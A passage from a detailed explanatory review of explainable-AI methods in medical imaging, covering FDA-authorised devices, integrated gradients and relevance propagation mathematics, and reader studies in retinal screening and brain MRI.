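# Explainable AI in medical imaging since 2019: how Grad-CAM, SHAP and relevance propagation have been used and what clinicians have found

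## Image classifiers in medicine and explanations made afterwards

Explainable AI in medical imaging is a set of methods for finding out why a computer model gave a particular answer about an X-ray, scan or photograph of the body. Most of these models are deep neural networks trained on many labelled examples to recognise disease. A typical one takes a chest X-ray and outputs a number, such as 0.82 for pneumonia, without showing what in the image led to it. Researchers therefore apply a second method to the trained network to explain its output, most often with a coloured overlay on the image.

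Imaging models are now ordinary commercial products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the medical devices using AI that it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 42 authorisations in the two decades up to 2015 and 331 in 2025 alone. Radiology's share fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025, as the shares of neurology and other fields grew.

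Lee and Youn caution that an entry on the list does not show that hospitals use the device. It is even weaker evidence that patients benefit. For about 96% of the devices, the manufacturer had to show equivalence to a product already on the market, which usually requires no new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

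The products also offer little explanation of their output. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed 104 image-reading products that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Fifty-nine percent only flag urgent scans for earlier reading and put no mark on the image. Giving no explanation was the most common approach. Products that offered one usually showed a location, drawn as a box or a heatmap. Five products described the finding in words, five gave measurements, and one showed similar past cases. Even this count is generous, because a box around a nodule may be only the product's answer, not a reason for it.

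### From pixels to a score

The standard image classifier of the past decade is the convolutional neural network. It takes in an image as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The first layer passes small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image. For a typical three-by-three kernel, the network multiplies the nine weights at each position by the nine brightness values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums, laid out in the same order, form a new grid called a feature map.

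A 3×3 kernel with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right gives a sum of 0 over an evenly grey patch. Over a patch with values of 10 down the left side and 200 down the right, the sum is 570, so the feature map has high values wherever the image goes from dark to bright across a vertical edge. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), a primer for radiologists, illustrates other kernels that detect horizontal edges or outlines. The network learns the kernel weights during training.

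After a convolution, the network usually sets negative values to zero, and every so often it shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The next layer runs its own kernels over the result, so each of its cells depends on a wider area of the original image and can respond to combinations of edges, such as a curve or a texture. The shrinking makes positions less precise. After five halvings, an image 224 pixels wide is reduced to maps only 7 cells across, which is why heatmaps made from the last convolutional layer look like soft blobs.

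The last layers combine the final maps into one output score for each possible diagnosis, and a final function converts these scores to values between 0 and 1. The values look like probabilities, but they show how strongly the network favours a diagnosis, not how reliable that diagnosis is. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practising radiologists, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) warn that a network may give a high score to a wrong diagnosis.

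Training starts from images with known labels. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the computer works backward through the network to find the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the procedure repeats over many batches of images. Many explanation methods use the same backward calculation with the weights held fixed, to find how the output score would change if a pixel, or a cell of a feature map, changed slightly.

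The owner of a trained network can print out every weight, but the weights are hard to interpret. In a linear regression, a weight has a fixed meaning, such as how much each extra millimetre of a nodule's diameter adds to the cancer score. A weight in a convolutional network has no such fixed meaning, because the same kernel passes over every part of the image and its results go through many further layers, where setting negative values to zero can let a signal through for one patient and block it for another. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that the millions of weights make direct inspection impractical. Interpretation is also difficult because, as *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* stresses, what the network has learned is spread over many units and builds up over many layers.

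### Explanations made after training

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Most of these methods use attribution, which gives each pixel, region or other feature a number for its share in the output. Colouring these numbers by size and laying them over the scan produces a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Models that are interpretable by design, such as short decision trees, instead provide the explanation through their own computation. According to Aktas and colleagues, post-hoc methods dominate clinical practice because so many of the tools in use are complex networks with no built-in explanation.

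Three families cover most of the attribution methods.

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output score is to small changes in the pixels or feature maps. Integrated gradients adds up the sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one, while Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.

Propagation methods work backwards from the output score, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, until the score is distributed over the pixels. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

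Perturbation methods alter the image, for instance by greying out one patch at a time, and record how the classifier's score changes. LIME fits a simple model to the scores of many altered copies, while SHAP divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory. In their general form, both can work without access to the network's internals, but they have to run the network many times.

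The categories of explanation methods overlap. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, masks the image with each feature map in turn instead of using gradients, so it is partly a perturbation method. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, classify the methods differently, giving Grad-CAM and its relatives their own group.

Each family of explanation methods defines "important" differently, so two heatmaps of the same prediction can differ without either containing a mistake. If they differ widely, for example if one marks a mass in the lung and the other marks the edge of the film, Aktas and colleagues advise looking at the validation data and reporting the discrepancy to the vendor. A doctor should not pick the map that fits her own reading, because then the check can only confirm what she already thought.

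### What the explanations are for

People want these maps for at least three jobs, and a map that serves one of them may be no good for another.

The best established use of these explanations is finding faults in models. A network will use any cue that predicts the label in its training data, even if the cue is not the disease itself, which researchers call a shortcut. Aktas and colleagues report that networks for detecting a collapsed lung have relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a network looks accurate on past cases but fails on untreated patients, who need it most. Accuracy figures from the same hospital would not expose the problem, but a heatmap centred on the drain might.

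Explanations are also meant to support doctors in making a diagnosis. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, a paper on prostate cancer grading, describes them as additional arguments for the user and as a way for developers to check that a system works as intended. A radiologist who sees that a model flagged a scan because of one particular nodule can look at that nodule again. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), four FDA scientists writing in their own name, argue that clinicians and developers have different needs. A developer wants a cause to act on, such as too few training images from one group of patients, while a clinician has to decide whether to use the output.

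The most speculative use of these explanations is to discover new signs of disease. Suppose a network predicts from an ordinary-looking brain scan which patients will later develop dementia. The regions behind the prediction could point to an early sign of disease that no textbook lists, or they could equally point to a shortcut. Someone auditing the model would treat an odd heatmap as a fault, while someone looking for new biology would treat it as a lead. Deciding between these interpretations requires separate evidence about the disease, not just the heatmap.

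### Faithful, plausible, useful

Suppose a hospital sends patients with suspected cancer to one scanner, which prints a small label in the corner of every image. A network trained on these images can score well just by detecting the label. A radiologist opens a case that the network classified as positive and sees a heatmap highlighting the tumour. The heatmap is plausible, meaning that it looks right to a clinician, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't reflect what the network computed. This can happen when the method that produces the heatmap responds mostly to edges and contrast, which are strong in a tumour. A more faithful method would highlight the label, and the radiologist would probably think the method was broken.

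Lago and colleagues, who call faithfulness "fidelity", give nearly the same example, a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by information printed in the background. Aktas and colleagues consider the plausible but unfaithful map the more worrying of the two failures because nobody can tell it from a good one by looking.

Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. To test plausibility, researchers usually measure localisation, which is how well the heatmap coincides with the region that experts marked as diseased. To test faithfulness, they delete the region the heatmap highlights and see whether the model's score falls, or they scramble the network's weights and see whether the heatmap changes, as it should if it depends on what the network learned.

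An explanation is useful if clinicians do the task better or faster with it than without it. This does not follow from the other two properties, and only an experiment with clinicians can establish it. In the scanner example, the highlighted tumour does not harm this patient, whose tumour is real. The harm comes later, when the reassured radiologist trusts the same network on images from another machine.

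Lago and colleagues propose testing explanations in a fixed order: consistency (whether the explanation stays the same when the image changes slightly), then plausibility, then fidelity, and usefulness last because clinicians' time is expensive. In their trial on 150 synthetic mammograms, heatmaps shifted noticeably with the X-ray dose and the rotation of the image, although the model's accuracy held steady. Under the proposed order, a heatmap that correctly shows that a model relies on the scanner label would fail on plausibility before anyone tested its fidelity. This may be acceptable for a device that shows heatmaps to doctors, but an audit would lose its most valuable result.

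For years, few studies formally tested their explanations. Aktas and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured the explanation's quality.

### Measuring what doctors do

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist working alone reads 200 mammograms, 100 with cancer and 100 without. She flags 80 of the cancers and clears 90 of the healthy cases. Her sensitivity, the share of diseased cases she catches, is 80%. Her specificity, the share of healthy cases she clears, is 90%. The 20 cancers she missed are false negatives, and the 10 healthy cases she flagged are false positives.

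Disease is far more common in test sets like this one than in a clinic. Among 1,000 women, 5 of them with cancer, the same radiologist would find 4 of the cancers and raise about 100 false alarms. Knowable Magazine notes that any test for an uncommon disease produces many false positives because most of the people tested are healthy.

Sensitivity trades off against specificity, because a reader who flags more scans as suspicious catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms in healthy women. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

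If the radiologist catches 90 of the 100 cancers with an AI tool, up from 80 without it, her odds of catching one rise from 80 against 20, or 4, to 90 against 10, or 9. The odds ratio is 9 divided by 4, or 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. The number of cancers she catches has risen by an eighth, though the odds ratio can make it sound as if it had more than doubled. Odds ratios are common in this literature, so it helps to look for the percentages behind them.

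Comparisons of this kind come from reader studies, in which clinicians read a fixed set of images under different conditions. Often each participant reads every image twice, once with the AI and once without. Participants might remember a striking case from the first session, so researchers leave some weeks between sessions, called the washout period, and may have half the participants start with the AI and half without.

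Average accuracy can hide two opposite errors. Over-reliance, or automation bias, is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. If a tool is wrong on 20 of 200 mammograms, and a radiologist follows 8 of those wrong answers and rejects 9 of the 180 right ones, she has accepted 40% of the bad advice and rejected 5% of the good. The 40% is an upper limit on over-reliance, because she might have made some of the 8 errors without the tool. Her unaided reading of the same images shows which ones. A heatmap that only makes the advice more persuasive will lead her to reject less good advice but accept more bad advice. To reduce both errors, it has to give her some sign when the model is wrong.

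The same errors are harder to see outside experiments, but they can still be detected. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that someone should talk to a radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool with 95% accuracy. At least four of those accepted results must be wrong. Kottler also sees radiologists start to dismiss a tool's good advice after it makes one silly mistake that no human would make.

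## Retinal photographs and the 2019 test of heatmaps on doctors

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Doctors screen for it with fundus photographs (colour pictures of the retina), looking for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessel walls, seen as red dots), haemorrhages, hard exudates (yellow deposits left by leaking vessels) and soft exudates (pale patches where nerve fibres have lost their blood supply). The usual scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow and threaten sight.

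Diabetic retinopathy is well suited to testing heatmaps because its early signs are small, separate spots that a doctor can check one by one. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten eye doctors grade 1,796 fundus photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was a retina fellow. They read images unaided, with the model's grades, or with the grades plus a heatmap. The grades appeared as a bar chart of the model's scores for all five levels, so a reader could see when two levels had similar scores. The reference standard was an adjudicated grade for each image.

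### Integrated gradients

The heatmaps came from integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Taly also worked on the reader study. The method corrects a problem with the plain gradient, which can be zero even for a pixel that strongly affects the model's prediction.

A heatmap of gradients can miss strong evidence in a real network when that evidence has already pushed the score to its ceiling. The same problem occurs in a simple model with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. If x is the amount of bleeding in an eye, then at x = 2 slightly more or less bleeding doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0. The heatmap would leave the bleeding blank, even though the bleeding is the only reason the output is 1.

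Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, and follows the output along the straight line between the two. Write x for the image, x′ for the baseline and α for the fraction of the way from baseline to image. The point on the line is then x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

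where i runs over the pixels. Each pixel contributes its gradient at that point, multiplied by the distance between its baseline value and its real one. Adding up pixel i's contributions from α = 0 to α = 1 gives its attribution:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The rate of change summed over the whole line equals the total change, so the attributions of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness.

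In the bleeding example, with a baseline of 0, the point on the line is 2α. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In practice, a computer averages the gradient at several points instead of solving the integral. The gradients at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their average of ½ gives the same attribution.

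The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the example were 1 instead of 0, the attribution would be f(2) − f(1) = 0, and the bleeding would again get no credit. For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black picture. For most networks, one can choose a baseline with a score near zero, so the attributions add up to nearly the whole score. The line from black to a fundus photograph is the same photograph at increasing brightness.

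A black baseline is slightly awkward for retinal photographs, because microaneurysms and haemorrhages are darker than their surroundings. Each pixel's attribution is multiplied by its distance from the baseline, so a fully black pixel gets zero however strongly the network responds to it, and a dark red pixel is multiplied by a smaller number than a bright one. The dimmest images between the baseline and the photograph also look unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so the network's gradients there may not be meaningful.

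The argument for integrated gradients rests on the mathematical axioms it satisfies. Besides completeness, these include implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their layers differ. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that layer-wise relevance propagation does not meet this condition. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also concern only whether the attributions are faithful to the network, not whether the network relies on signs of disease.

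### Better on diseased eyes, worse on healthy ones

Sayres and colleagues first measured how well the readers detected moderate or worse retinopathy. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| Model's grades | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
| Grades plus heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

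Nearly all the gain came from the grades. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with moderate or worse disease, unaided readers with these averages would catch 79 cases and raise about 31 false alarms. With the grades, they would catch 87 or 88 cases and raise about 35 false alarms. With the heatmap as well, they would catch roughly one more case and raise about five more false alarms, but the intervals overlap so much that the true difference could be zero.

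Specificity at this threshold also does not count the error of calling a healthy eye mildly diseased, because that is not a false alarm for moderate disease. Measured by exact agreement with the five-level reference grade, the model's grades alone made readers more accurate (P < 0.001). Grades plus heatmaps raised accuracy for patients with retinopathy (P < 0.001) but lowered it for patients without (P = 0.006). Healthy eyes make up most of any screening programme. They made up about 70% of the images in this study, according to Ehsan Rahimy, one of its investigators and a consultant to Google, in Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019).

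A heatmap could mislead a doctor about a healthy eye because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. If one region gets +0.50 and another −0.48, the total is a reassuring 0.02, but a display that colours only positive values will show a bright spot, which a doctor may well mistake for a sign of disease. This may have happened in the experiment, but that is a guess. Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) note in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* that readers in the Sayres study overcalled healthy eyes less as they learned to use the maps.

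The heatmap may have helped readers with certain images. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) report results for nine readers and 1,804 images in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, another abstract from the same project. On eyes with disease, readers chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the model's grades and 61.5% with the heatmap as well, while the model alone managed 57.5%. The margins were about 5.5 points either way, so the additional gain from the heatmap is uncertain. The heatmap added most when the model was unsure about a diseased eye, when the photograph was poor, and when an eye with proliferative disease had features that readers often missed, such as scars from earlier laser treatment. In both abstracts, the heatmap added nothing beyond the model's grades for most images.

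The results also varied with the doctors' experience. Rahimy told Modern Retina that general ophthalmologists started out less accurate than the model and matched it with its help, while retina specialists started out equally accurate and surpassed it with its help.

Part of that benefit probably came from the bar chart. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, a Google post by Sayres and Krause (2018), describes an eye with moderate retinopathy that two of three unaided doctors marked as healthy. The model also gave its highest score to "no retinopathy", but it gave some weight to "moderate", and all three doctors who saw those scores, without a heatmap, got the answer right. One hand-picked eye proves little, but it shows how a model can be wrong and still help if doctors can see its uncertainty.

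Readers became more confident but slower with each added layer of assistance. They did not know beforehand that they were being timed. Grading time fell in all three conditions over the course of the experiment, most sharply with the heatmap, so some of the extra time went to learning an unfamiliar display.

### Whether the bright areas are lesions

There is little reason to expect a heatmap to help if it highlights the wrong parts of a diseased eye. Van Craenendonck and colleagues tested how well heatmaps match the lesions in retinal photographs. They trained three common networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3) to grade retinopathy and applied ten heatmap methods to each, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They then compared the heatmaps with lesion outlines from IDRiD, an Indian image collection in which retinal specialists had marked microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates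 and soft exudates pixel by pixel.

To calculate their score, they divided each photograph into 100 squares and counted how many of the 15 squares with the most lesion were also among the 15 with the most heat. Eleven shared squares out of 15 would score 0.73, and picking squares at random would score about 0.15. Microaneurysms make up only 1% of the lesion pixels but are crucial for spotting early disease, so each of their pixels counted about 47 times as much as a haemorrhage pixel.

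Average scores for the 30 combinations of network and method ranged from 0.21 to 0.51. VGG16 with Grad-CAM scored highest, and it scored 0.48 on 27 images held back for checking. All combinations scored better than a random map, but the best still missed about half of the squares that mattered most. For single lesion types, the best scores ranged from 0.29 for soft exudates to 0.42 for microaneurysms, and the best combination varied by lesion type.

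VGG16 generally scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than the other two networks, although InceptionV3 graded slightly better. So a network can grade well and still produce maps that look worse to an expert. It may be using signs that nobody outlined, such as changes in the shape of vessels. Van Craenendonck and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. The scores therefore measure localisation, and a low score could result from the heatmap method, the network or the experts' outlines.

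*Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of a paper published in 2022, also used three network architectures. Researchers had usually judged saliency maps by altering pixels and measuring how the network's score changed, without involving experts, so this study checked the maps against clinicians' judgments. Integrated gradients did well at finding lesions, as did guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network.

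Some of the same researchers later compared both methods with a network that is interpretable by design. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a network that divides the photograph into overlapping patches, each 33 pixels square, and scores each patch separately. The average of the patch scores determines the diagnosis, so the map of those scores is part of the computation. A penalty during training keeps most of the map close to zero. On the main test set, the network performed modestly worse than a standard one, with an accuracy of 90.6% against 91.4% and an AUC of 0.904 against 0.935.

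Three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 photographs. Of the regions that the patch network scored highest, 94% contained a marked lesion, compared with 66% for guided backpropagation on the standard network. On five outside collections with marked lesions, the figures were 66% to 97% for the patch network and 0% to 34% for guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients was also much less precise than the patch network. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients had both looked good in the earlier validation but looked poor on another network and other images, so a heatmap method's good result on one system may not hold on another. The comparison measured only how many highlighted regions contained a lesion, and didn't count lesions that the maps missed.

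Patch scoring suits early retinopathy because the signs are small and local. Djoumessi and colleagues expect its explanations to be poorer when lesions cover large parts of the retina, as in advanced disease.

Glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, is even harder to explain with a heatmap. Doctors judge it partly from the proportions of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Every eye has a disc, so a heatmap can correctly highlight it without showing what is wrong with it. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, describe a study that applied several heatmap methods to glaucoma photographs and found that the heatmaps differed considerably from ophthalmologists' annotations. The newer *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* presents a classifier built with Google's Vertex AI and lists the lack of any direct test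 of interpretability among its limitations.

*A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* finds that testing of explanations in the field is still weak and often consists of a few clinicians looking at examples. It recommends measuring faithfulness, stability and overlap with expert outlines. Researchers could already measure overlap, since IDRiD and similar collections contain the outlines.

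### Precise explanations in the hands of readers

Djoumessi and colleagues also tested their network with six ophthalmologists, in an experiment much like the one from 2019. The ophthalmologists had to decide whether an eye had any retinopathy, including the mild stage, which even specialists find difficult. Each condition used 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild retinopathy and moderate retinopathy, and the experiment was designed so that the network was wrong on a quarter of them. In the third condition, the ophthalmologists saw up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence for disease.

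| | Unaided | Network's answer | Answer plus boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all eyes | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Again, most of the improvement came from the model's answer, and the explanation added a little. The boxes seem to have helped most with mild disease, where readers did significantly better than unaided only when they had the boxes. But the increase from 61.7% with the answer alone to 73.3% with boxes was not itself significant (P = 0.13). On healthy eyes the boxes made no clear difference, so the harm that Sayres and colleagues found did not reappear, though a study this small could easily have missed it.

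The clearer gain was in speed. Readers with boxes were about a quarter faster than readers with the answer alone, whereas the 2019 heatmaps slowed readers down. A dozen boxes may be quicker to use than a heatmap because they give the reader a short list of places to check. Confidence barely changed, from 3.8 on a five-point scale unaided to 3.6 with boxes.

When the network was wrong, neither form of help changed accuracy significantly. That is mildly encouraging, but the result is based on only six readers and 15 images per condition. Three of the readers were also co-authors who had marked the lesions for the comparison of maps, so they may have understood the boxes better than most doctors would.

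### What clinicians think they understand

An explanation can also raise trust without making the AI more accurate. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, 30 optometrists assessed retinal cases with an AI diagnosis, sometimes with a coloured overlay outlining structures in the scan. Participants trusted the system significantly more when they saw the overlay, although the diagnoses were equally accurate without it.

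*Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025) examined how clinicians interpret such output. The AI checked for eye damage from cancer drugs in a different kind of eye image, optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to make cross-sections of the retina. One investigator interviewed 27 clinicians (ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists). They first heard an introduction to basic AI concepts, then assessed the AI's analyses of realistic cases.

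In their systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) rate this study among the few in the field with a low risk of bias, though they mistakenly describe all 27 participants as ophthalmologists. They report that the participants saw six types of AI output, that actual comprehension varied considerably between types, and that participants often overestimated how well they had understood. They do not quantify this overestimation, but it is awkward for a literature that relies heavily on asking doctors whether an explanation was clear. Of the 33 studies in the review that explicitly measured understanding, 25 reported a benefit, typically from ratings of clarity, structured tasks or usability questionnaires.

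Wysocki and colleagues themselves emphasized trust more. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in the AI when its output matched expert opinion. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, explanations led experienced clinicians to trust it less, but less experienced clinicians had mixed responses. Clinicians in all three groups said they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training.

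## Brain MRI and relevance propagation

Alzheimer's disease kills nerve cells, which shrinks the brain. Early on, the loss is usually clearest on a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan in the medial temporal lobe, especially in the hippocampus, which is essential for memory. Healthy people also lose brain tissue as they age, so on a scan the disease differs from normal aging in degree. Unlike diabetic retinopathy, Alzheimer's leaves no separate spots to compare with a heatmap.

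In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019), Böhle, Eitel and colleagues trained a network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from healthy controls and used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain each result. They knew of no earlier use of LRP in classifying a disease from structural MRI. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research collection that also supplied data for most of the later studies. The paper reports 969 scans from 193 patients and 151 controls, although its training, validation and test sets add up to 1,069. All scans of one person went into the same set, so the network could not score well by recognising people it had already seen. It correctly classified 88.0% of the 172 test scans, which came from 30 patients and 30 controls.

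### Dividing the score

LRP treats the network's score for Alzheimer's as a fixed amount, called relevance, and divides it among the voxels, the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional scan. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. Each unit hands all its relevance to the units that fed it. If Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and Rᵢ←ⱼ is the share that unit i in the layer before receives from it, then

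Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ

In LRP, a unit that feeds several later units sums the relevance it receives from each of them. Under the conservation rule, no layer gains or loses relevance, so the voxels' relevance adds up to the output score, as *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* explains. This resembles the completeness property of integrated gradients, except that LRP needs no baseline image.

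Conservation fixes the total but not how to divide it. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. The contribution zᵢⱼ is the input's value multiplied by its weight, so

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

If a neuron has inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and relevance 1, the inputs contribute 3 and −2, which sum to 1. The basic rule therefore gives the inputs relevance of 3 and −2, which still adds up to the neuron's relevance of 1.

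The basic rule becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −1.49, the contributions would be 3 and −2.98, with a sum of only 0.02, and the inputs would get 150 and −149. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the size of the sum:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε × sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the inputs get relevance scores of about 25 and −24.8. These add up to 0.17 instead of 1, so the epsilon rule gives up some conservation for stability. In practice, ε is usually much smaller than 0.1.

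The alpha-beta rule divides the positive contributions (z⁺) and the negative ones (z⁻) separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ

Setting α = 1 + β keeps the total unchanged. With β = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance. The rules give very different results for the original neuron:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 2.73 | −1.82 |
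| Positive-only, β = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Alpha-beta, β = 4 | 5 | −4 |

Suppose input 1 responds to a shrunken hippocampus and input 2 to healthy tissue beside it. Under the basic rule, the heatmap shows the hippocampus in red as evidence for the disease and the healthy tissue in blue as evidence against it. Under the positive-only rule, the network and its score are the same, but the blue area disappears, so a doctor would not learn that any part of the scan counted against the diagnosis.

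Böhle and colleagues mainly used β = 0. With a higher β, healthy tissue reduces the relevance of affected tissue nearby. This could hide a small damaged structure, which matters because early Alzheimer's can be very local. But the positive-only rule ignores negative contributions. If the second weight in the example were −1.4, the neuron's output would fall from 1 to 0.2, yet the rule would still give input 1 all the relevance and input 2 none. *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity* instead used β = 4 because it worked well in practice.

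### What the Alzheimer's maps marked

Böhle and colleagues compared LRP with guided backpropagation, which shows where a small change in the scan would most change the score. The average guided backpropagation maps of patients and controls looked much alike, while LRP maps had far more relevance in patients than in controls. At least part of that difference comes from conservation, the property that the relevance in each LRP map adds up to the score for Alzheimer's. Anyone the network classifies as a patient therefore gets a brighter map.

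Guided backpropagation gave the highest values for the scans that the network misclassified, most of which were of healthy people classified as patients. The network's scores for these scans were probably close to the boundary between the two classes, so small changes to a scan could easily change them. LRP highlighted roughly the same areas in these healthy people as in real patients, but with less relevance.

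Hippocampal volume provided a more independent check. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus had more LRP relevance there (a correlation of −0.56). Guided backpropagation showed no such relationship (0.10, P = 0.77). The LRP result again depended on the choice of rule, with the correlation weakening to −0.36 at β = 1.

Böhle and colleagues first ranked brain regions by total relevance, but this mostly picked out the largest ones. They therefore also ranked regions by relevance per voxel and by "gain", the ratio of a region's relevance to its average in healthy controls. The regions with the most gain included the transverse temporal gyrus, hippocampus, planum temporale and amygdala. The hippocampus and amygdala are well-known sites of damage in Alzheimer's, but the other two are in the brain's hearing areas, where few neurologists would look first. The ranking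 by gain was the least stable of the three when β changed.

The maps varied widely between patients. Among patients with a score above 90%, Böhle and colleagues picked out the two whose maps differed most. In one, the relevance lay mainly in the hippocampus and other parts of the temporal lobe, and in the other mainly in frontal areas and the upper temporal lobe. Alzheimer's has subtypes that affect different areas, and the maps might reflect these, but the researchers left this question to future work.

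### Checking the maps against visible lesions

Heatmaps are easier to check in multiple sclerosis (MS) because the disease leaves visible lesions. The immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres, and the damaged patches appear bright on a type of MRI scan called FLAIR. Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, applied LRP to a network that separated 76 patients from 71 healthy people. Because 147 people are very few for training a deep network, they first trained it to recognise Alzheimer's on 921 ADNI scans. This raised its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 71% to 87%, though the test set contained only about two dozen people. A much simpler program that used only each person's lesion volume reached 88%.

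In patients, lesions received 9.7% of the positive relevance although they made up only 0.41% of the training images, so the network gave them extra weight. But about 90% of the positive relevance lay elsewhere. A lesion's effect also depended on its location. Lesions beside the rear of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled chambers, counted towards MS, while those near the front or away from the ventricles often had no effect or even counted against it. Neurologists would not dismiss a lesion for being in those places.

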